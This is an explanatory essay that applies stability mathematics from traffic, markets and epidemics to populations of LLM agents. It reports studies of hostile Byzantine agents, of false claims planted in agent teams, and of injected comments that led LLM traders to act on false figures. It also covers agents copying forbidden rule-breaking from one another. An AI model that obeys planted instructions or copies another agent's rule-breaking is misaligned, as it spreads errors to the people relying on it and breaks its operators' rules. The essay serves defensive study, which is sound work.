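Braking gently at 0.5 meters per second squared, an automated car would take about nine seconds to build a surplus of 20 meters. By then it would be going about 4.5 meters per second (16 km/h) slower, and the drivers behind would have to slow down too. The method needs fewer automated cars because each one handles a whole group, but it requires a road with room for the slowdown.

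## From a line of cars to a network with faulty or hostile agents

One stabilizing car can offset 20 or more human drivers partly because of how cars are arranged in a lane. Four features of that arrangement matter most, and a population of AI agents may have none of them.

- Cars keep a fixed order, so a wave has to pass through the stabilizing car to reach the drivers behind it. An AI agent may read messages from many others at once, so an error can reach it by routes that bypass the stabilizing agents.
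- Influence runs mostly one way, from the front of the line to the back. Two AI agents that reply to each other can pass an error back and forth, and it may grow each time.
- Drivers react in a roughly fixed manner, which a few coefficients can describe. An LLM agent's response depends on wording and on everything else in its context. In the two-road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, one added sentence sent nearly all the agents to the other road.
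- Nobody on the road is trying to defeat the stabilizing car. Drivers who cut in front of it just want to get home sooner. On the open internet, some agents may have owners who profit when other agents are wrong.

Standard mathematics can handle networks and loops. How LLM agents respond to errors is a matter for experiments, and hostility changes the problem altogether.

### When a disturbance dies out in a network

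Let *x*ᵢ(*t*) be how far agent *i* is from normal in round *t*. For a trading agent this might be an error in a price, and for an agent that writes reports it might be the probability of repeating a false claim. While deviations are small, each agent's next deviation is roughly a weighted sum of the deviations it has just read. For all the agents together,

*x*(*t* + 1) = *W* *x*(*t*)

where the entry *W*ᵢⱼ is the part of agent *j*'s deviation that turns up in agent *i* one round later.

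Some patterns of deviation keep their shape from round to round and only change in size, by a factor that is an eigenvalue of *W*. If every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, all disturbances eventually die out, but if any is above 1, some disturbances grow. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies this boundary to false claims that circulate among LLM agents.

Suppose three agents read one another, and each agent's next deviation is 0.6 times the sum of the other two. If all three are off by 1, they will be off by 1.2 in the next round and 1.44 in the one after, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.2. Now replace one of them with a stabilizing agent that uses a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.6. The largest eigenvalue λ then solves

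λ² − 0.6λ − 0.12 = 0

which gives λ ≈ 0.76. After ten rounds, the disturbance has shrunk to less than a tenth of its original size instead of growing sixfold.

One agent in three is a large share, though, and the arithmetic gets less favorable in bigger groups. Suppose that each of *n* agents reads all the others and multiplies their average deviation by *g*, except for *m* stabilizing agents that don't react at all. The largest eigenvalue is

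*g* × (*n* − *m* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

so in a large group the threshold share is about 1 − 1/*g*. With *g* = 1.2, a group of 100 needs 17 stabilizing agents. If the same 100 agents formed a one-way ring, with each reading only the agent ahead, one stabilizing agent would be enough, because every disturbance would have to pass through it. When everyone reads everyone, a stabilizing agent removes little more than its own contribution. A share of 5 percent is then enough only if *g* is below about 1.05.

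The eigenvalue test can also be misleading. In a one-way line no message returns, so all the eigenvalues of *W* are zero if agents react only to what they have just read. The line passes the test even if every agent enlarges the disturbance, as the drivers in the worked example do. The disturbance disappears only by leaving the back of the line. The amplification factor is a better guide for a one-way line.

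Agents also make new mistakes. If every round adds an error of size *e* to the slowest-fading pattern, the total levels off at *e*/(1 − λ), which is 20*e* when λ is 0.95. A barely stable network may therefore still contain a lot of error.

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, show how much new mistakes can matter. They had a small language model carry out a 12-step calculation in three kinds of team. A chain of 12 agents was the most stable by their eigenvalue measure, but its cumulative error was 2,094, compared with 1,184 when four agents proposed an answer at each step and a judge combined them. Parks and Alharthi explain that averaging four independent answers halves the random part of the error. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team with a judge needed about five times as many model calls. That team was also nearly twice as sensitive as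 the chain when the researchers shifted the starting value, so averaging doesn't help much if all the agents begin with the same mistake.

### Steering a network through a few agents

In *pinning control*, control engineers steer a whole network by acting on a few of its nodes. A pinned agent holds a target value whatever the others do. The other agents move towards whatever values they read, so they move towards the target.

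Suppose that an ordinary agent's deviation would grow by 5 percent per round by itself, but that the agent also moves a fraction *c* of the way to the average of the whole group. If a share γ of the group is pinned at the target, each round multiplies the ordinary agents' average deviation by

1.05 − *c*γ

The threshold share is therefore 0.05/*c*. If ordinary agents move halfway to the average each round, pinning 10 percent of the group is enough. If they move only a tenth of the way, half the group must be pinned. So a small minority can steer the rest only if the rest move fairly far toward the average each round. Piccoli reviews related results for models of bird flocks and of human opinion. In one opinion model, whether controlling a few agents can prevent an unwanted cluster depends on how strongly the agents influence one another.

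In a network, the share of agents that are stabilizing matters less than how much of what ordinary agents read comes from them. Suppose 1,000 worker agents read only a hub, and the hub reads all of them. If the hub is pinned, each round multiplies every worker's deviation by 1.05 − *c*, so this one agent stabilizes the other 1,000 as long as *c* is above 0.05. If one worker were pinned instead, it would supply only a thousandth of what the hub reads and have almost no effect.

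Errors in real teams of LLM agents follow this pattern. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim in teams of a manager and several workers. The claim reached every agent when they planted it in the manager, but when they planted it in a worker it reached only 9.7 percent of the agents in one software framework and 15.9 percent in another.

Good information may work the same way. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave retrieved documents either to every agent in a team or to one agent chosen using their model of the team. With two of three language models, helping one agent gave about the same accuracy as helping every agent, or slightly better, with 55 to 60 percent of the computation. With the third, an older model, helping one agent was less accurate by a wider margin.

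Pinning has two practical difficulties. First, the pinned agent must know the right target, as the stabilizing car must know the steady speed, and a hub that is confidently wrong does more harm than any other agent. Second, an owner who controls 5 percent of the agents on the open internet usually can't make them the hubs.

### What a hostile agent changes

Pinning also works when some agents start with the wrong value. Suppose 100 agents repeatedly report a number that should be 50. Ninety ordinary agents move to the average of all the reports each round, and five stabilizing agents always report 50. The other five start at 100. If they then average like the ordinary agents, the whole group settles at 50, because only the stabilizing agents keep their value fixed.

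But if those five agents are hostile and keep reporting 100, the ordinary agents settle at 75. If the hostile agents report 1,000 instead, the ordinary agents settle at 525. In general, with *m* stabilizing agents and *h* hostile agents that report *H*, the ordinary agents end up at

(50*m* + *hH*) / (*m* + *h*)

The number of ordinary agents doesn't affect the outcome. Keeping their values at 51 or below against a single hostile agent that reports 1,000 would require 949 stabilizing agents.

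A minority that succeeds on the road may fail in a network with hostile agents, mainly because a hostile agent can choose the size of the disturbance after seeing the defense. A stop-and-go wave, by contrast, is only as large as the drivers' reactions make it, and a car can't go slower than zero. The stabilizing agents could counter hostile reports by exaggerating in the opposite direction, but they would have to predict what the hostile agents will report next.

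### Discarding extreme values

A better defense is to change how agents combine the values they receive. In the simplest form of *resilient consensus*, each agent discards the *F* highest and *F* lowest values, then averages the rest with its own. *F* is the largest number of hostile agents it expects to hear from. If no more than *F* of the agents it hears from are hostile, every remaining value lies between two honest values, so hostile agents can't move an honest agent's value outside the range of honest values.

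In the example with 100 agents, setting *F* to 5 would make a report of 1,000 harmless, but only if the 90 ordinary agents used the filter. If only the five stabilizing agents used it, and no longer insisted on 50, they would be no safer than the rest. The ordinary agents would drift towards the hostile value, and the filter would keep their 90 wrong reports because those reports would be in the middle of the range. The filter protects a population in which most agents are already well-behaved.

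The network also needs enough connections, or the agents may never agree, even if none of them is hostile. For example, one group of five agents might start at 0 and another at 10, with each agent reading the other four members of its own group and one member of the other group. With *F* = 1, an agent in the first group receives four 0s and one 10, discards the 10 as an extreme value, and stays at 0. Agents in the second group stay at 10 for the same reason.

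LeBlanc and colleagues worked out in 2013 how many connections are enough. In at least one of any two groups with no members in common, some agent must hear from at least 2*F* + 1 agents outside its group. Agreement then follows as long as no honest agent hears from more than *F* hostile ones. For *F* = 1 this means three outsiders, whereas the agents in the example hear from one. A driver who watches only the car ahead couldn't use such a filter, because discarding the highest and lowest values would leave nothing. Reading many agents at once lets errors bypass a stabilizing agent, but it also makes this defense possible.

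### Why more than two thirds must be honest

A hostile agent may also send different messages to different agents. Computer scientists call such an agent *Byzantine*, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors.

The difficulty already appears with three agents. Suppose agent A sends B a vote to attack, but C tells B that A voted to retreat. B can't tell whether A sent them different votes or C misreported A's vote. Lamport and his co-authors proved that, without signatures, a group of any size can guarantee agreement only if more than two thirds of its agents are honest. If agents sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, C can't misreport A's vote, and this bound no longer applies.

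The filter has the same limit. In one example, ten agents all read one another and *F* is 4. Four agents are hostile, three honest agents are at 0, and three are at 10. The hostile agents report 0 to the honest agents at 0, and 10 to those at 10. An honest agent at 0 receives six 0s and three 10s, discards four values from each end, and is left with one 0. Likewise, an honest agent at 10 is left with one 10, so neither group ever changes its value.

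With three hostile agents and *F* = 3, the trick fails. The seven honest agents can't split evenly, so suppose four are at 0 and three at 10. An agent at 10 receives four 0s and five 10s. It discards the three lowest and three highest values, which leaves one 0 and two 10s, so it begins to move towards the larger group at 0.

This bound limits the share of hostile agents. It doesn't set a minimum share of stabilizing agents, though the two are easy to confuse. If 5 percent of a population are stabilizing agents and the other 95 percent react badly without being hostile, the bound doesn't apply, and the minority may succeed as it does on the road. If 40 percent are hostile, agreement can fail even when every other agent is well-behaved.

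LLM agents don't always reach agreement, even where the theory allows it. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of them could settle on a number when no agent preferred one number over another. Agreement was unreliable even without hostile agents, and it became rarer in larger groups. Most failures were stalls and timeouts, and few involved a subtly corrupted value.

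In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), 15 honest agents based on a very small model faced a growing number of hostile ones. Agreement sometimes failed with fewer hostile agents than the theory permits. A filter that discards extreme values raised the success rate to about 100 percent, but the test was easy for the filter because the hostile agents pushed towards the extremes of the range and had no information about the filter. An informed attacker would probably report values just inside the range the filter keeps.

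Most messages between LLM agents are text, which a program can't sort from lowest to highest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the filter by having each receiving agent judge how much confidence a message deserves. An earlier method relied on the sender's stated confidence, which a hostile agent can overstate.

### Errors in teams of LLM agents

Most errors in agent teams are probably accidents. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six systems, most of which had two to five agents. Performance fell by 23.7 percent in teams that worked in a line, 10.5 percent in teams of equals, and 5.5 percent in teams with a hierarchy. In a line, each agent receives only one version of the work. Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did best because an agent at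 the top sees several versions of the same work and can notice when one is wrong.

They also tried two remedies, which were telling every agent to challenge the work it received and adding an agent, the Inspector, that read every message and corrected errors before passing it on. A faulty coder had cut the success rate of a three-agent programming team from 76.2 to 43.3 percent. Using both remedies raised it to 75.0 percent, recovering 96.4 percent of the loss. The Inspector resembles the stabilizing car because every error has to pass through it. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

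Agents that check others' work don't always help. When Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions, it spread to every agent in five of six frameworks, including some with a reviewer. Whether a reviewer helps may depend on the type of error. A reviewer can find a bug by reading or running the code, but it may have no way to check a plausible notice about where the data are kept.

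Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared team structures across 260 combinations of model, task and team. They report "error amplification" relative to a single agent, and these figures look like the amplification factors of traffic theory:

| | Single agent | Independent agents | Agents that debate as equals | Central coordinator | Coordinator plus direct messages |
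|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Tasks failed | 53% | 63% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

But the amplification figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused over a whole run, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' text. The independent agents sent one another no messages, so their figure of 17.2 can't describe an error that grows from one agent to the next. Failure rates also differ much less than the amplification figures do, and amplification didn't significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures.

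Agents working independently left out necessary context in 24.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent under a central coordinator. The independent teams joined the agents' answers without comparing them, whereas a coordinator checked the work first.

### Has anyone measured an amplification factor?

There doesn't yet seem to be a general per-step amplification factor for LLM agents comparable to |*F*| for drivers. Several groups have measured similar quantities, but their results disagree.

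Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, passed answers along chains of up to three agents and scored the unsupported claims in each version. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, which means that each of the two handovers multiplied it by about 0.80 on average. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9 to 76.9 percent, possibly because later agents removed some correct claims along with the unsupported ones.

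In the rewriting test by Hammond and colleagues, wrong answers rose from about 4 percent to more than 40 percent after eight rewrites. Each rewrite may have multiplied the existing error by about 1.33, or it may have added about 4.5 percentage points of new errors without amplifying the old ones. The starting and final figures fit either explanation, but the remedies differ. A stabilizing agent early in the chain can prevent later amplification, but it can't prevent new errors further along.

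Xie and colleagues fitted a network model to the spread of their planted claim. While few agents have adopted the claim, the model is approximately

*s*(*t* + 1) = ((1 − δ)*I* + β*A*) *s*(*t*)

Here *s* lists each agent's probability of having adopted the claim, *A* records who reads whom, and *I* is the identity matrix, which carries each agent's current state forward. β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading it from another, and δ is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it. For teams in which everyone reads everyone, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025.

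If those values held in a team of four, the claim would initially spread by a factor of 0.975 + 0.37 × 3 ≈ 2.1 per round. One agent that never adopted the claim would reduce the factor to about 1.7, and two would reduce it to about 1.3. Three of the four agents would have to reject the claim to bring the factor below 1, because agents that adopt it almost never drop it. A minority therefore could not stop the spread just by refusing to repeat errors. It would have to correct the other agents, which means raising δ.

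Xie and colleagues also tested a program that checked the claims in every message, and it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. But every message passed through that program, and a minority of agents in an open population could not intercept every message.

In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) measured the influence along each link between three LLM agents that judged one another's work. The coefficients ranged from 0.157 to 0.352, so influence faded quickly along a chain. However, the coefficients describe how far one agent's preferred style of reasoning shifted another's choices, not how errors spread. Liu also reports eigenvalues above 1 for fully connected groups, but this follows from the definition of the matrix, which gives every agent a weight of 1 on itself. Any positive influence between the agents therefore pushes the largest eigenvalue above 1.

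Yu and colleagues come closest to what traffic engineers do. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and had another model score how much each agent's input and output changed. From these scores they fitted a separate response for each agent, then multiplied the responses along every path through the team. They used the result to rank how much the final answers would change, and this ranking's correlation with the actual one was 0.83 to 0.85 for three language models. The correlation was only 0.36 to 0.58 for a formula fitted directly to the start and end of the process, without the individual agents.

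This suggests that measurements of individual agents can predict how errors spread through a team, at least in relative terms. But the predicted sizes were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the direct formula's 0.25 to 0.26. A threshold share depends on these sizes, so nobody can yet calculate one for LLM agents as Bahavarnia and Taha did for cars.

Yu and colleagues also compared giving an error to one agent with putting the same error in material that many agents read. Average accuracy across six types of team fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the shared material. A stabilizing agent can't intercept an error that reaches the others directly from its source.

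## Markets: stabilizing traders and how much they can absorb

A trader can counteract a price change but can't keep it from reaching others, because everyone in a market sees the same price. Someone who buys while the price is falling raises it, and everyone else then sees the corrected price.

Markets are probably the closest existing case of oscillation among software agents, because programs trade with one another at high speed and exchanges record every trade. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied a contract that follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. In early May 2010, 16 automated accounts, out of more than 15,000 that traded the contract, did about a third of the trading.

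Trend followers buy because the price has risen, which raises it further, so they amplify price moves much as the drivers in the worked example amplify a wobble. Value traders, the stabilizing agents in this setting, estimate what the asset is worth, buy below that value and sell above it.

### A market with two kinds of trader

William Brock and Cars Hommes published a widely used model of such a market in 1998. In *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Hommes describes traders who choose between the two strategies based on past profits. It is easier to start with a fixed share of traders using each strategy.

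Today's price depends on what traders expect tomorrow's to be, because they will pay more for something they expect to sell for more. Let *x* be the gap between the price and the asset's value. Value traders, a share γ of the market, expect the gap to close at once. Trend followers expect the next gap to be *g* times the last one they saw. If *r* is the interest rate per period, the price equation in *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models using Neural Networks* (2019) reduces to

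*x*(*t* + 1) = [(1 − γ) × *g* / (1 + *r*)] × *x*(*t*)

apart from random shocks. The part in square brackets is an amplification factor, and the price settles if it is below 1. The threshold share of value traders is therefore

γ = 1 − (1 + *r*)/*g*

This is almost the same as the threshold of 1 − 1/*g* for a large network in which everyone reads everyone. A market is such a network, because traders read one another through the price. The interest rate lowers the threshold slightly, because traders discount what they expect to receive later.

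Suppose the asset is worth 60, interest is 5 percent per period and *g* is 1.5. The threshold share of value traders is then 30 percent. If a shock lifts the price to 70 and 40 percent are value traders, the gap shrinks from 10 to about 2 in ten periods. If only 20 percent are value traders, the gap grows to 38 in that time and the price reaches 98. A share of 5 percent would be enough only if *g* were below about 1.1. With *g* = 2, nearly half the market would have to be value traders.

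In this version the price drifts away on one side of the value. Many trend followers instead expect the price to move further by *g* times its latest change. The price then swings above and below the value, but the threshold stays the same. At the threshold in the example, one full swing takes about 11 periods.

*Dynamical Models of Stock Prices Based on Technical Trading Rules Part II* (2014) shows that even a market made up only of trend followers settles if they respond weakly enough. However, it settles at a new price, which may be unrelated to the asset's value. Value traders are useful partly because they pull the price back toward that value.

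### Why a calm market can lose its value traders

Value traders make money by buying low and selling high if the price returns soon enough, whereas stabilizing cars mostly benefit the drivers behind them. A market can therefore attract value traders without anyone organizing them, though it can also drive them away.

In Brock and Hommes's model, the share of trend followers is

1 − γ = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β*D*))

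where *D* is how much more trend-following has recently earned than value trading, and β is how strongly traders react to the difference. When both strategies earn the same, half the traders use each. In the example with *g* = 1.5, that is a comfortable margin, since the price settles as long as trend followers make up less than 70 percent. They pass 70 percent once β*D* exceeds about 0.85.

This can happen without a bubble. Estimating an asset's value takes research, which costs money, while anyone can read a price chart. When the price equals the value, both strategies forecast it equally well, but only value traders pay for research, so trend-following is more profitable by that amount. If the research cost is high enough, or traders react to it strongly enough, γ falls below the threshold even while the market is calm, and the next small shock grows. Value trading becomes attractive again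 when the price turns, and the cycle can repeat.

This can happen even when traders know the fundamental value. In *Booms busts and behavioural heterogeneity*, Hommes and in 't Veld (2017) fitted a switching model to stock prices. In the model, all traders know the fundamental value and disagree only about whether a deviation from it will fade or continue.

A developer who adds value-trading agents that make up 5 percent of a market may raise γ by less than 5 percentage points, because some existing value traders will switch strategies if the new agents make value trading less profitable. The developer's agents can hold their share only if they keep value trading while it loses money.

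### Right about the value but out of money

A value trader needs capital to keep to the strategy. Suppose an asset worth $60 trades at $90. A value trader with $50 borrows a share, sells it for $90 and plans to buy it back at $60, for a gain of $30. If trend followers first push the price to $140, the trader has lost the whole $50. The lender will demand the share back, so the trader has to buy at $140, which pushes the price up further. Capital acts like the gap in front of a smoothing car, which can also run out before the slowdown ends.

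De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed in 1990 why traders who are right don't simply bet more. Traders with mistaken, changeable beliefs may become more mistaken before they become less so, which creates a risk for anyone who has to close a position soon. Informed traders therefore hold back, and the price can stay wrong even if there is no doubt about the asset's value. The mistaken traders may even earn more on average, because they take on more of the risk that they create.

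Shleifer and Vishny added in 1997 that many informed traders manage other people's money. When a mispricing widens, their funds show losses. Clients who judge them by recent results then withdraw money, and the funds have to close their positions just when the opportunity is greatest. So these traders' capacity to stabilize the market can shrink as the disturbance grows.

The two-type model leaves this out. Its value traders never run out of money, so its threshold, which depends on the two types' shares of the population and reaction strengths, is the same for a shock of 1 as for a shock of 100.

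### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In the 2010 flash crash, the shock was larger than the stabilizing traders could absorb. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary.

Traders were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, waiting buy orders for the E-mini, the contract that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program aimed to supply 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had once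 needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, when it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell all day but hold very little at any time, bought many of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., while trading nearly 140,000 contracts overall. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell about 3 percent in four minutes.

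Then the high-frequency traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m. they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, and the price fell by another 1.7 percent. Buy orders fell to less than 1 percent of their morning level. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

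### Trading a lot and holding little

A trader can absorb only as much of a sale as it is willing to hold. The 16 high-frequency accounts did about a third of the trading before the crash, but that share doesn't measure how much selling they could absorb.

| 6 May 2010 | E-mini contracts |
|---|---|
| The fund's planned sale | 75,000 |
| Excess of long-term investors' sales over their purchases, 2:32 to 2:45 p.m. | about 30,000 |
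| Most that high-frequency traders held at once | about 4,000 |
| Most that other market makers held at once | about 1,500 |

Kirilenko and colleagues found that both groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days they studied. The excess of sales was at least five times that, so doubling the number of these traders would not have been enough to absorb it. Their share of the trading indicated little about this limit.

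The high-frequency traders didn't behave unusually during the fall, either. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how these traders' holdings moved with the price, though the pattern did change for the other, slower market makers. The high-frequency traders kept to their normal limits, which were far too small to absorb the sale. According to the theory that Kirilenko and colleagues draw on, the limits are small because it is expensive to be constantly ready to trade, so intermediaries carry less risk than a rare, very large sale would require. Once they reach their limits, they buy more only at a much lower price.

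It is also doubtful whether the high-frequency traders were stabilizing agents. Ordinary market makers tended to buy when the price fell, whereas high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second that it rose and were especially active just before it moved. In the three days before the crash, they accounted for 34 percent of the purchases that took up existing sell offers, but 58 percent of the last such purchases before a price rise.

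Most of the excess went to other traders, many of whom probably bought E-minis while selling the underlying shares. They could take on more because the two positions offset each other, but selling the shares passed the pressure on to the stock market. An agent that hedges this way may therefore destabilize a second market in the course of stabilizing the first.

In its reply to the official report, the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said the fund's sale was only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume during the sale. Those percentages are a poor measure of the sale's effect, because traders can exchange 27,000 contracts while the buyers' combined holdings grow by 200. The regulators similarly warned that high volume doesn't reliably mean a market can absorb a large order.

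### Why one pause helped and others did harm

A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If the resulting chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about half a percent, the exchange's safeguard pauses trading for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

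The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while the price was rising rapidly, so the fall must have ended for some other reason than the seller stopping. The timing is fairly strong evidence that the pause ended it, though nobody can test what would have happened without the pause. It probably worked by breaking the feedback loop and giving slower buyers time to arrive.

Pauses had the opposite effect on individual stocks. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. Each pause was sensible for the firm, which needed to check its data, but together the pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept coming. Some firms returned with less attractive offers, and a significant number withdrew completely. A few shares traded for one cent, and others for $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that market makers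 never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those a few minutes earlier.

The exchange's pause stopped both buyers and sellers, whereas a firm's own pause removed only that firm's trading. A rule such as "stop if conditions look abnormal" is therefore risky for stabilizing agents. If they all follow it, they will all leave just when the population needs them. A pause that applies to everyone is safer, but only the market's operator can impose one. The SEC soon introduced such a pause for individual stocks, at first as a trial. It stopped trading in a stock for five minutes after the price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

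### Language models in simulated markets

Experiments with LLM traders suggest that good behavior in a uniform market says little about behavior in a mixed one. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 experiment on human traders with groups of six LLM agents. Over 50 periods, each agent predicts the next price, and the actual price is

(average prediction + 3) / 1.05

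which makes the asset worth 60. More accurate predictions earn more. The agents know the dividend (3) and the interest rate (5 percent), so they could work out the value, but nobody gives them the pricing formula.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in groups of identical agents and counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five models formed bubbles, four of them in every run. Three newer models stayed at or very near 60. The other seven formed no bubbles but mostly made biased predictions. Human groups had formed bubbles in five of six markets. Most of the models that formed bubbles were of middling ability, able to extrapolate a trend but not to work out the value reliably. One of them, Qwen3-14B, stopped forming bubbles when researchers switched off its reasoning mode.

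Three 2025 studies found that LLM traders were calmer than people or behaved much like value traders, according to Saxena and colleagues, who suspect those experiments used too little variety. When they put six different models in one market, bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the models formed bubbles on their own. Some bubbles began after 25 quiet periods.

Agents predict the next period's price knowing prices only up to the previous period, so an agent that extends the latest change in a straight line must extend it for two periods. In the two-type model, this corresponds to *g* = 2. Two such agents in six give an average reaction of 0.67, well below the limit of 1.05. The price should therefore have settled if the other four had kept predicting 60, unless the two extrapolated much more steeply. Prices actually rose above roughly 655, the highest level possible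 if the two most stable models in the group had stayed at 60, so those models must have changed their predictions.

In a second test, Saxena and colleagues put one newer model, either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash, among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both newer models began by predicting 60, then switched to following the trend, and every run produced a bubble. The rewards made the switch likely, because a prediction that missed by more than 7 earned nothing, so an agent that kept predicting 60 would have earned nothing while the price was above 67.

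The two models affected the market differently after they switched. Bubbles took an average of 6.6 periods to form in a market of six Qwen agents. With GPT-5 Mini, which moved gradually from value to trend, they took 9.2 periods. With Gemini-3-Flash, they took 6.1 periods and also burst sooner. In its written justifications, Gemini forecast the other agents' predictions and used them to choose its own. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini, so the more successful trader made the market less stable. In another 1990 paper, De Long and his co-authors described a similar effect, in which informed traders buy early because they expect trend followers to push the price up later.

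LLM traders may not switch strategies exactly as the Brock and Hommes formula assumes, though. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) simulated a year of trading with several recent models and found that the models' strategy switching only partly matched theories of how human investors behave.

### When the stabilizing traders share a mistake

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* varies the share of LLM traders from none to all of the market. The other traders place random orders. Over 100 rounds, the asset's value jumps from 100 to 120 and then drops to 90, and each LLM agent receives a noisy estimate of it. The price followed the value more closely as the share of LLM agents rose. This held for all three models tested, and the model that traded most strongly on a given gap between price and value did best.

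The result reversed when every agent also received eight comments per round falsely claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. The price error rose with the share of LLM agents, and when they made up the whole market, it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price towards the value fell from 100 percent to between 42 and 68 percent, depending on the model. The agents were following instructions in the comments to use the lower figure, so an agent that checked its sources might have done better.

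More agents can't average out an error that they share. Suppose each agent's trading has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error for *N* agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second doesn't. In a separate test of seven models, the second term was about half of a single model's variance. Using models from different companies didn't significantly reduce the correlation. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that similar training data may also lead LLM traders to crowd into the same strategies. A minority of value traders that all run on one model may therefore act more like one large trader than many independent ones.

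This experiment can't show what share of traders must be value traders to stop a bubble, because random orders don't amplify price moves as trend followers do. Saxena and colleagues used trend followers, but they didn't systematically vary the number of value traders, and their value traders abandoned the strategy. None of these experiments tests a committed minority, meaning agents that keep to their estimate of value whatever the others do.

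Under the two-type model, if the trend followers in such a test of the six-agent market extrapolate in a straight line, two agents that always predict 60 would be too few to stabilize the price, and three would be just enough. One such agent could not prevent a bubble if the other five followed the trend, and the price could rise to about 806 before the cap of 1,000 on predictions stopped it.

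## Rule-breaking that AI agents learn from each other's example

A trader that switches to following the trend is reacting to a price, but an AI agent can also pick up a behavior just by seeing that another agent used it, even when its own instructions forbid it.

Copying of this kind spreads much like a disease, and epidemiologists have a simple condition for when a disease dies out.

### How many immune agents stop an outbreak

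Let *R* be the average number of further cases that one case causes while everyone else is still susceptible. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak grows, and if it is below 1, the outbreak shrinks. Now suppose that a share *p* of the agents never copy rule-breaking but otherwise do nothing about it. If they are scattered at random, a share *p* of each case's contacts leads nowhere, so each case causes only *R*(1 − *p*) new ones. That is below 1 when

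*p* > 1 − 1/*R*

Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021) call this the herd immunity threshold in *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*. The threshold is 20 percent of agents when *R* = 1.25 and 75 percent when *R* = 4. The formula has the same form as the one for a large group in which everyone reads everyone, so an immune share of 5 percent is again enough only if *R* is below about 1.05.

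Immunity may also be imperfect. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* points out that the coverage needed depends on how well a vaccine works. If the "immune" agents resist only 90 percent of the time, the share needed at *R* = 4 rises from 75 to 83 percent. If they resist 70 percent of the time, even a population made up entirely of them couldn't stop the spread.

A silent minority below the threshold mostly protects itself. In the simplest epidemic model, an outbreak with *R* = 4 reaches 98 percent of the population. If a quarter of the agents are immune, *R* falls to 3, but the outbreak still reaches about 94 percent of the rest.

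Careful placement can reduce the share of well-behaved agents needed. Vegvari and colleagues cite a model of a mild form of smallpox in Brazil, in which the best choice of people to vaccinate cut the number needed by a third. But as with hubs, the owner of a few agents usually can't choose those agents' place in the network.

### When honest agents also warn

A warning lowers *R* in a second way, because it makes the remaining agents less likely to copy what they see. Suppose each agent sees the work of six others. An ordinary agent that sees one cheater also sees five other agents, and each of those is honest with probability *p*. If a warning from any of them multiplies the chance of copying by *w*, each case causes

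*R* × (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *p*)⁵ + *w* × (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵)]

new cases. The first term in the square brackets covers agents with no honest neighbor, and the second covers those that receive a warning.

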